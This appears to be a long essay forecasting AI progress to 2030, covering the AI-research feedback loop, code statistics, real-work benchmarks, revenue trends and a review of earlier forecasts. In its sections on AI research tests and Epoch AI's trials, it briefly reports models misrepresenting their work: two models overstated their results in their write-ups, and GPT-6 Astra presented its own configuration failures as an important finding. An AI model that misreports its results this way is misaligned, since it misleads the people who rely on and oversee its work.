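A jump and a lasting acceleration could both be real. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. With an earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, the difference between a 1.63-fold and a 1.9-fold pace is about 4 points a year, or nearly 17 points over four years.

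### A late change in training?

Even a lasting acceleration might have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's pace on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have gained the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

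This would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes every developer. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, but the reasons for that estimate aren't public.

If reasoning training explains Anthropic's steeper trend, progress should continue at a fairly steady rate, whereas a strong feedback loop would make the trend steepen again. AECI scores from the next year or two should help distinguish these explanations, though a weak loop could also look like a steady trend.

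### How much faster would researchers have to work?

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Research labor directly affects algorithmic efficiency, but progress also comes from training compute, which was already growing.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then doubles 3.6 times a year, with 2 doublings from training compute and 1.6 from efficiency. Doubling that total pace without faster growth in training compute would require 5.2 doublings a year from efficiency, more than three times as many as before. If efficiency were already growing tenfold a year, its pace would have to rise by a factor of 2.6. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

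Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, with exponents of 0.5 each, doubling the growth rate of efficiency takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now have to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

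A tenfold gain in this sense means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one, including reading, thinking and meetings. That is a bigger gain than having ten times as many employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied the same strict definition to an earlier survey, in which Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times, and considered even that gain very unlikely.

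The required gain in labor also depends on how research speed is modeled. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used a formula in which overall research speed rises with labor to the power of 0.55, so a 3.5-fold gain in labor would double it. Anthropic's April estimate of the required gain was far higher, at about 40-fold, or roughly ten times the fourfold gain that its staff reported. Because the estimates range so widely, a staff survey can't establish how much faster the company is improving its models.

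Surveys also have problems. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's past research had found that people have trouble estimating how AI affects their work.

### Why more code need not mean as much more progress

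Anthropic has published some striking figures on the use of its models:

- In the second quarter of 2026, engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".
- In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to Infobae's October 2026 report on Anthropic's securities filing.
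- Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to a September post from the company. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work.

Kwa estimated how much the eightfold increase might speed up research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Research as a whole would then be about 1.8 times as fast, according to the same formula for labor and compute.

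The result barely depends on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other, because researchers shift their time toward whatever is most useful. But it assumes that new code is as valuable as old code. Models often write longer code for the same job, and people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, Kwa's central guess from an earlier experiment, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. Researchers would then be 2.1 times as productive and research about 1.5 times as fast.

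Applying the simple formula to the 45-fold figure would make research nearly three times as fast, which is at the upper end of what METR considers plausible. The jump from 8-fold to 45-fold in one quarter suggests that the two figures measure different things or that much of the extra code has little value. Code counts help show how people work, but the AECI is much closer to what a forecaster wants to extrapolate.

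The 26% figure has a similar weakness. AI can lead a task without making an important discovery, and the tasks it takes over first are probably the easiest to specify and check. If the remaining 74% includes the steps that limit progress, automating the rest of a researcher's work will speed up research only up to a point.

### Tests of AI doing research

AI does best on research tasks with a clear measure of success. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In another test, CORE-Bench, models try to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

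Inventing a new method is harder. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. Both could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully match it.

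The test covered only one research problem, and both models worked without people to suggest or reject ideas. Its results are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, where researchers can choose the direction and leave much of the engineering to AI. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

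The gap between engineering and invention matters more for how the loop develops than for how large it is now. If people have to supply most of the important ideas, the number of people and how fast they work will limit progress once AI has made everything else fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, so it is hard to judge how much confidence that finding deserves. The finding also doesn't extend to 2030.

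### What the loop would do to a projection for 2030

If AI that does AI research speeds up progress and the gain lasts, a projection fitted only to earlier data will be too low, because that data comes from a period when research depended almost entirely on human labor. The speedup may already have begun. Claude Fable 5.2 is well above the trend line that Ho and colleagues fitted in late 2025, but one strong model could also explain the gap.

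The next table starts from Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 in November 2026 and uses 14 points a year as the pace without a feedback loop. The other paces are only illustrative because METR measured the acceleration on a different index.

| Pace after November 2026 | ECI at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 232 |
| 1.4 times as fast throughout | 255 |
| Twice as fast throughout | 290 |
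| Twice as fast until the end of 2027, then 14 points a year | 248 |
| Twice as fast at first, with the pace halving every two years | 236 |
| Twice as fast at first, with the pace doubling every two years | About 430 |

The scenarios in the last two rows start at the same speed but end almost 200 points apart. In one, harder problems and limited compute gradually slow research, and the score in 2030 is only 4 points higher than without the loop. In the other, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and the score goes far beyond the range where the index is meaningful. We can't use METR's estimate of the current pace to judge which is more likely, because both scenarios begin with a doubling.

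Using 14 points a year as the starting pace probably counts some of the acceleration twice, because Epoch AI fitted that line to models released up to June 2026, eight months after the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. The second row is therefore a better guide than the third to what a lasting gain might add across the industry. Its extra 23 points would outweigh the 18 points lost in the worst case considered for a compute slowdown, though having fewer chips for experiments would also weaken the feedback loop from AI doing AI research.

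The effect on the time horizon is larger. If the horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, an extra 23 points would make it about 24 times as long in December 2030, and an extra 58 points about 3,000 times as long.

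## Do rising test scores carry over to ordinary work?

Rising test scores carry over to ordinary work, but later and less evenly than one would expect from a single index. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%. That same month, Epoch AI found that none of six models could do its staff's work to the standard it expects of employees. A forecast of an ECI of 232 at the end of 2030 would be a forecast of test results, and a forecast about jobs would need further evidence.

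### Why a large gain in scores can have a small effect at work

Most measured progress is in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked and reasoning training helps most. If a model's score on coding problems rises from 50% to 90%, the model may also have become better at planning a budget, but the coding score is weak evidence of that.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two more reasons why scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Designers often build benchmarks to distinguish new models from older ones rather than to compare them with people, so a model with a record score may still perform worse than a competent employee. Developers also sometimes train models for particular tests, as a school might coach students for an exam.

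Even a model that matched experts on every computer task could not do most jobs alone. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer, and considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition. But the definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

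### Will less clearly defined work improve more slowly?

According to 80,000 Hours, the strongest case for slow progress is that AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at work with unclear goals, a lot of background context and results that take months to appear. Software can't quickly check such work, so developers can't easily reinforce good attempts, and the training data contains few examples of it. Most office jobs consist largely of this kind of work, so AI would remain a tool and people would still determine how fast progress goes.

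Product launches provide much less feedback than tasks that software can grade. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million solutions that software could grade within moments. A company that launches ten products a year gets only ten results, and each depends on prices, competitors and luck as well as the original decision. People still learn to make such decisions within a few decades, so millions of examples can't be necessary. AI might need to learn much more efficiently to do the same.

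The reply is that AI is improving at this work too, but from a lower base. 80,000 Hours notes that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its set. Some skills also transfer between fields. For example, o1 became better at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. Judging a business plan is also usually easier than writing a good one, so developers can use AI to grade work that a simple program can't.

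There are signs that rising test scores carry over to ordinary work. In January 2026, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said that AI's work began well and then turned into "garbage". By May, he said AI agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced degrees in finance weeks or months. In March, *The New York Times* found that most people preferred AI writing to passages by famous novelists. However, neither example involves a long project with slow feedback, and Griffin's change of mind is only an anecdote.

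The two sides disagree about whether AI's ability to do ordinary work trails its programming ability by a steady delay or falls further behind each year. Settling this requires repeatedly measuring how well AI does ordinary work, with people rather than programs judging the results.

### What happens when people judge the whole result?

Success rates fall sharply when a reviewer has to accept the finished work. In August 2025, METR published a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of it was ready to use without changes. Common faults included missing documentation and too few new tests, which matter to the people who maintain a program but don't stop it from running. The model is now old, so while the result is evidence that the two kinds of scoring differ, it is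 weaker evidence of how much they differ today.

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses human judges to evaluate AI on work from other professions. It covers 44 occupations in nine industries, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the person on just under half of the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so on about 71%.

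OpenAI chose GDPval's industries by their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake, because AI's impact is far from evenly spread and many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the most valuable uses of frontier models, but a sample that reflects the whole economy is more useful for estimating AI's effect on ordinary work.

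The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because the AI has to complete a whole paid project. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* describes 240 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, including architectural drawings, video animation, music production and data analysis. The AI receives the client's original brief and files, and judges can compare its result with the work of the professional the client paid. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project.

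Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety ran the first round. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.8%. On GDPval, published a month earlier, the best model had matched or beaten people on nearly half of the tasks. Both tests used realistic professional work, so the choice of tasks and the standard of success can make AI look nearly expert or almost useless.

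Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gave much higher scores. The table sets them beside each model's ECI.

| Model | ECI | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

On these four models, freelance work improved along with the ECI. We can estimate how closely by using the ECI's own logistic curve. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They rose from about 0.27 for GPT-6 Astra to 0.70 for Fable 5.2, over 5 ECI points:

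slope = ln(0.70 / 0.27) / 5 ≈ 0.19 per point

The same calculation from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 gives a slope of about 0.15. If the ECI rises another 14 points in a year, those slopes predict a Remote Labor Index score of 86% to 91% by November 2027. Four models are too few to rely on, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort. The curve also assumes that a perfect score is possible, although judges may disagree about what a client would accept.

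An S-shaped curve also helps explain why models can seem to make no progress for years. With a slope of 0.19, a gain of 10 ECI points raises a score of 0.1% to only about 0.7%, but raises a score of 30% to 74%. The 2025 scores were at the flat bottom of the curve. This supports the "lower base" reply for self-contained projects, where clients can write down what they need. It is weaker evidence about work inside an organization, where much of the information a worker needs isn't in any brief.

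### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. In February 2026, Anson Ho tried this with tasks from his own job as a researcher. AI failed every task, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports, research planning and studies of data centers. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

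Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, meeting 65% of the requirements on Epoch AI's checklists. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to automating the jobs.

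The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

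A model's work can improve for a long time before anyone can hand a whole task over to it. For example, suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90%, it does so 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster on the hard requirements, so the rise would be less regular, but most of the practical benefit would still come late in the model's improvement.

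Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. Hong and colleagues expect AI's economic impact to grow as AI becomes this reliable at more tasks.

On November 17, Epoch AI published a new round of tests of models on its own work. Hong tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2, released eight days earlier, had set a record on Epoch AI's index.

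The trial is limited evidence about jobs in general. Epoch AI is a small research institute with demanding standards, and its staff both set the tasks and judged the results. The October rules were also stricter than ordinary employment, where a new employee can ask a colleague what a chart is for. But the rules suited the claim that most needs testing, that AI could replace a worker rather than just help one.

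Results varied more in a simulated workplace. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where they had to handle changing responsibilities and follow the organization's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. A business that uses a cheaper model may therefore see much less progress than the frontier scores suggest.

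### Can AI learn on the job?

New employees usually become more useful over their first months because they learn from mistakes. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure whether AI can learn this way. A model repeatedly plays *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, and researchers check whether its results improve with practice. When the benchmark launched in summer 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that models learned from experience.

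That finding is already out of date. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten games, almost as much as human players did. A weakness that had seemed basic therefore shrank within months, which again favors the view that AI is behind at such work but catching up.

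Playing ten board games is still very different from working in a job for ten months. A game has fixed rules and a clear outcome, and the player can start again after losing. Many workers have to act before they know how their last decision turned out, and they can't undo that decision.

*SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) tested AI under those conditions in a simulated year of greenhouse trials. An agent has four greenhouse compartments on a site whose crop, equipment and prices it doesn't know. It decides which climate settings to try, when to plant and whether to stop a crop early. At the end of the year, it recommends one setting, which the benchmark scores in weather the agent hasn't encountered.

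Across 48 sites, three low-cost language models ended up near a standard grower's setting. They did clearly worse than Bayesian optimization, a long-established statistical method for choosing the next experiment, which had started from that same setting. The models planted all their crops in two batches, so measurements taken during the season never changed what they planted, but those measurements didn't help the other methods either. When Feng had other methods reanalyze the evidence the models had collected, the recommendations were not significantly better. The models' weakness therefore seemed to be more in where they started and which experiments they chose than in how they interpreted the results.

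Frontier models might do much better, and the greenhouses were only simulated, but the result does show that cheap models can do worse than an old statistical method when experiments are few and slow. 80,000 Hours raises the related possibility that AI can't learn many important tasks without years of real-world data. If so, AI would get better at those tasks only as fast as companies used it and collected the results.

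### How one slow task limits a whole job

Even large gains in one part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose a programmer spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to build, talking with colleagues and reading existing programs. AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else. If p is the share of time spent on the faster task and s is how many times faster it becomes, then:

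total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Work that used to take a 40-hour week now takes 22 hours, with 2 spent on coding and 20 on tasks that AI hasn't changed. Even if coding took no time, output could only double. The table shows the result for other jobs.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Output if that share is ten times faster | Output if that share takes no time |
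|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Extending AI to more of a job therefore matters more than further speeding up the part it already does. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster, making that half instant would raise output by another 10%. Extending the tenfold speedup to three-quarters of the job would raise output by about 70%.

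The formula often understates the gain because it assumes that each finished product still needs the same mix of coding and other work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that researchers could gain more by switching to projects that use huge amounts of basic engineering. Kwa's formula for AI researchers, which allows for such switching, would put the gain from tenfold faster coding at about 3.2 times instead of 1.8. Few jobs are this flexible; a nurse whose paperwork became instant could see more patients, but couldn't replace the visits with more paperwork.

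The time people spend checking AI's work reduces the gain further. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and the person starts from scratch if the attempt is bad. With a 2.5% success rate, the job takes an average of 10.75 hours, which is longer than doing it without AI. The average falls to 6.9 hours with a 41.3% success rate and to two hours with a 90% success rate. A company might have ignored AI for this job in 2025 and had good reason to adopt it in 2026. It would save even more time if workers could repair a bad attempt instead of starting again.

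### What would $10 trillion of AI revenue mean?

Revenue avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, because customers judge the work and pay with their own money. Todd calls it the hardest measure to game. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI companies are earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled each year for over four years. If it exactly tripled each year from now on, it would reach $10 trillion a year in 4.2 years.

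The next table starts from $100 billion at the beginning of October 2026. The fastest rate is the one 80,000 Hours gives for the first nine months of 2026.

| Growth per year | Revenue reaches $10 trillion | Annual revenue at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Spring 2033 | $1.9 trillion |
| 3 times | December 2030 | $10.7 trillion |
| 5.5 times | Mid-2029 | $140 trillion |

The last row can't be right, because the world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. Growth would have to slow well before the end of 2030 unless AI had enlarged the economy enormously. Tripling would reach the same limit in early 2033.

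Ten trillion dollars would be 8% to 10% of today's world output. Workers receive roughly half of that output, so $10 trillion would equal nearly a fifth of all the world's pay. If customers paid half as much for AI as for the same work done by people, $10 trillion would buy work worth more than a third of all current pay.

Programming alone couldn't support $10 trillion in revenue. If the world has 40 million programmers and each costs an employer $50,000 a year on average, the total is $2 trillion. Reaching $10 trillion would require AI to do a large share of ordinary office work, or a great deal of valuable work that nobody does now. 80,000 Hours similarly expects that systems earning that much would be close to AGI, meaning they could do most remote work. We therefore can't use the revenue trend to settle whether AI will spread beyond checkable tasks, because the trend can continue to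 $10 trillion only if AI does spread that way.

Recent growth is also a poor guide to the long-run rate. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd put the pace in early 2026 at eightfold a year. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company earns $80 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $20 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

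That effect ends when the faster company earns most of the revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, already well over half of the industry total. Growth also seems to have slowed. If revenue grew at an eightfold annual rate for the first three or four months of 2026 and at a 5.5-fold rate over the first nine months, the rate after the spring was between four- and fivefold.

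A chip shortage might limit revenue for a while, but it needn't keep it from reaching $10 trillion. Todd estimates that the world's computing power could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. Each of these virtual workers would have to bring in $100,000 a year to reach $10 trillion. If computing power doubled every year for four years, there would be 1.6 billion of them and each would need to bring in only about $6,000, though finding useful work for so many would be a harder problem than the chip shortage.

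If AI stayed weak at long, poorly defined work, that demand would run out. 80,000 Hours expects that companies would first automate the virtual tasks that software can check, and then revenue would stop growing. Competitors with open-weight models, which anyone can download, would then catch up and force prices down. They may not be far behind, since Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model roughly matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. Lower profits would make it harder to pay for the next generation of models, so if AI failed to spread into ordinary work, test scores could eventually rise more slowly too.

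## How have earlier extrapolations fared, and what is now forecast for 2030?

Earlier extrapolations mostly predicted the direction of AI progress correctly but not its speed. Forecasters expected advanced mathematics to take AI years longer than it did, but several expected software agents to improve faster in 2025 than they did. Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. One forecaster gives 60% odds that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its coding AI. Researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task. These two forecasts are about different milestones, which explains only part of the gap.

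### Steinhardt's "GPT-2030"

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described the language model he expected in 2030. He measured past rates of improvement and extended them, allowing for reasons they might change. He also drew on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. His essay, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, warns that starting from current systems and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable underestimates progress in a fast-moving field.

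| Expectation in June 2023 | Expected date | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| 92% on the MATH benchmark (Metaculus) | 2025 | Models had saturated it by September 2024 |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Metaculus) | 2028 | AI reached gold-medal level in 2025 |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | 2030 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |
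| Superhuman hacking | 2030 | By 2026, AI had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades |
| Several days of human-equivalent work without correction | 2030 | GPT-6 Astra reached a 50% horizon of about one working week in September 2026 |
| A general-purpose model that can assemble a detailed model car (40% chance) | 2030 | Still open, with robotics behind other fields |

The forecasts in the table that have come true did so earlier than predicted, although Steinhardt's predictions surprised even him when he made them. Some outcomes match the forecasts only loosely. For example, a time horizon isn't the length of time an agent can work unsupervised.

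Steinhardt used computing power to estimate how much work such a model could do. The computation used to train GPT-3 could have run it for 900 billion tokens. He put human thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 505 tokens, so 900 billion tokens equal about 3,400 years of thought. For 2030, he projected enough computing power for a model to do 1.8 million years of work (with a range of 400,000 to 10 million) at about five times human speed. The forecast doesn't cover how good that work would be.

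### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

A year later, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to his abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Together they multiply effective compute by 10 a year, or 10,000 in four years. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", which meant turning chatbots into agents.

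Aschenbrenner compared the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" if another step of that size happened by then.

Aschenbrenner's growth rates have held up fairly well. He projected that effective compute would grow tenfold a year, which is close to the usual estimate of twelvefold. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall far behind. Revenue also grew more slowly than he expected. He projected that a leading company would make about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the frontier companies combined reached that rate only around the end of September.

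Nobody can yet judge the step from compute to AGI, which was always the weakest part of the argument. Comparing models to students of different ages is an analogy, and counting orders of magnitude doesn't show how many AGI requires. Aschenbrenner had in mind a model that could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI was still short of that in late 2026.

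### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He acknowledged that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thought the detail was worth including anyway.

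The detail also made it possible to check the story. The table gives some results from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
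| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Real progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged by category. When each of the 15 predictions was weighted equally, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the overall figure depends on how much weight computing power is given.

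In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

The scenario's forecasts for 2026 have been too low in some cases and too high in others. The leading company in the scenario has revenue of $55 billion a year, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. In a central version of the model behind the scenario, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In September, it was about three hours, according to 80,000 Hours. Closing that 40-fold gap by December would take more than five doublings in four months. In the chapter "China Wakes Up," the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects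 in mid-2026, but the authors had seen no sign of that by August.

Press coverage overstated how much the forecasts behind AI 2027 had changed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that superintelligence was now forecast for 2034. But 2027 was the date in the scenario, not every author's median forecast. Lifland's median for a similar coding milestone had been 2030. In February, he expected full coding automation in the early 2030s, and Kokotajlo expected it in 2029.

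Their predicted dates then moved earlier again. The forecasters now track the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, AI Futures Project (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update made only small changes.

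### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In September 2025, Epoch AI used existing benchmarks to forecast that by 2030 AI would be able to, among other things, write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. It presented these abilities as a minimum, which did not include proving substantial new theorems without help.

A year later, one of OpenAI's internal models had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. AI also solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The models generated more than 100 billion tokens in the process. Epoch AI's list still holds as a set of minimum abilities, but within about a year it was badly wrong as a description of mathematics in 2030.

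Software progress is also ahead of the forecast. Ajeya Cotra's essay *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) notes that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. Each would have taken a person many weeks or months. Both were imperfect and neither is scientific software, but they are complex programs.

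Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The benchmark's problems range from Olympiad level to questions that would normally need a specialist. The best model scored about 2% when Epoch AI introduced it, and OpenAI reported 25% for o3 in December 2024. In August 2025, Todd forecast scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, models had saturated even the hardest tier.

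This mistake is easy to make when scores are still low on an S-shaped curve. Suppose FrontierMath has a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, and the frontier rises 14 points a year. The odds of a correct answer then multiply by e^(0.2 × 14), or about 16, each year. A score of 25% in December 2024 would become 85% a year later and 98% by September 2026. A benchmark can therefore go from hard to saturated in under two years without any break in the underlying trend. The slope is invented, though, so this example doesn't prove that Todd could have predicted the result.

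The next test is Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions software can check. In September 2026, Epoch listed six as solved by AI. Forecasters can't assume the score will follow the usual curve to 100%, because nobody knows whether all the problems can feasibly be solved.

### Forecasts that lasted weeks or months

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

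Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours, so Cotra's forecast required only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. She judged the forecast much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. In September, GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours matched the 80th percentile of her original forecast, almost four months before the end of the year. If the horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, it will be a little over 80 hours at the end of the year, so her revised forecast may turn out slightly too high.

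Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research first overestimated the pace of progress and then underestimated it. At the start of 2025, he saw a good case for very fast progress that year, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. After METR measured GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, he lengthened his timelines, expecting the horizon to double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. That trend implies a one-week horizon in July 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached one week about ten months earlier, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

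Using data up to April 2026, researchers also forecast the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. They projected that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes in September. That estimate is uncertain because Astra did so well on the existing tests that the researchers added ten imaginary sets of long tasks and gave it zero on each before fitting the curve.

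Confident predictions of failure have fared no better. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could say with some consistency that the object moves. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought useful AI agents were a decade away. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

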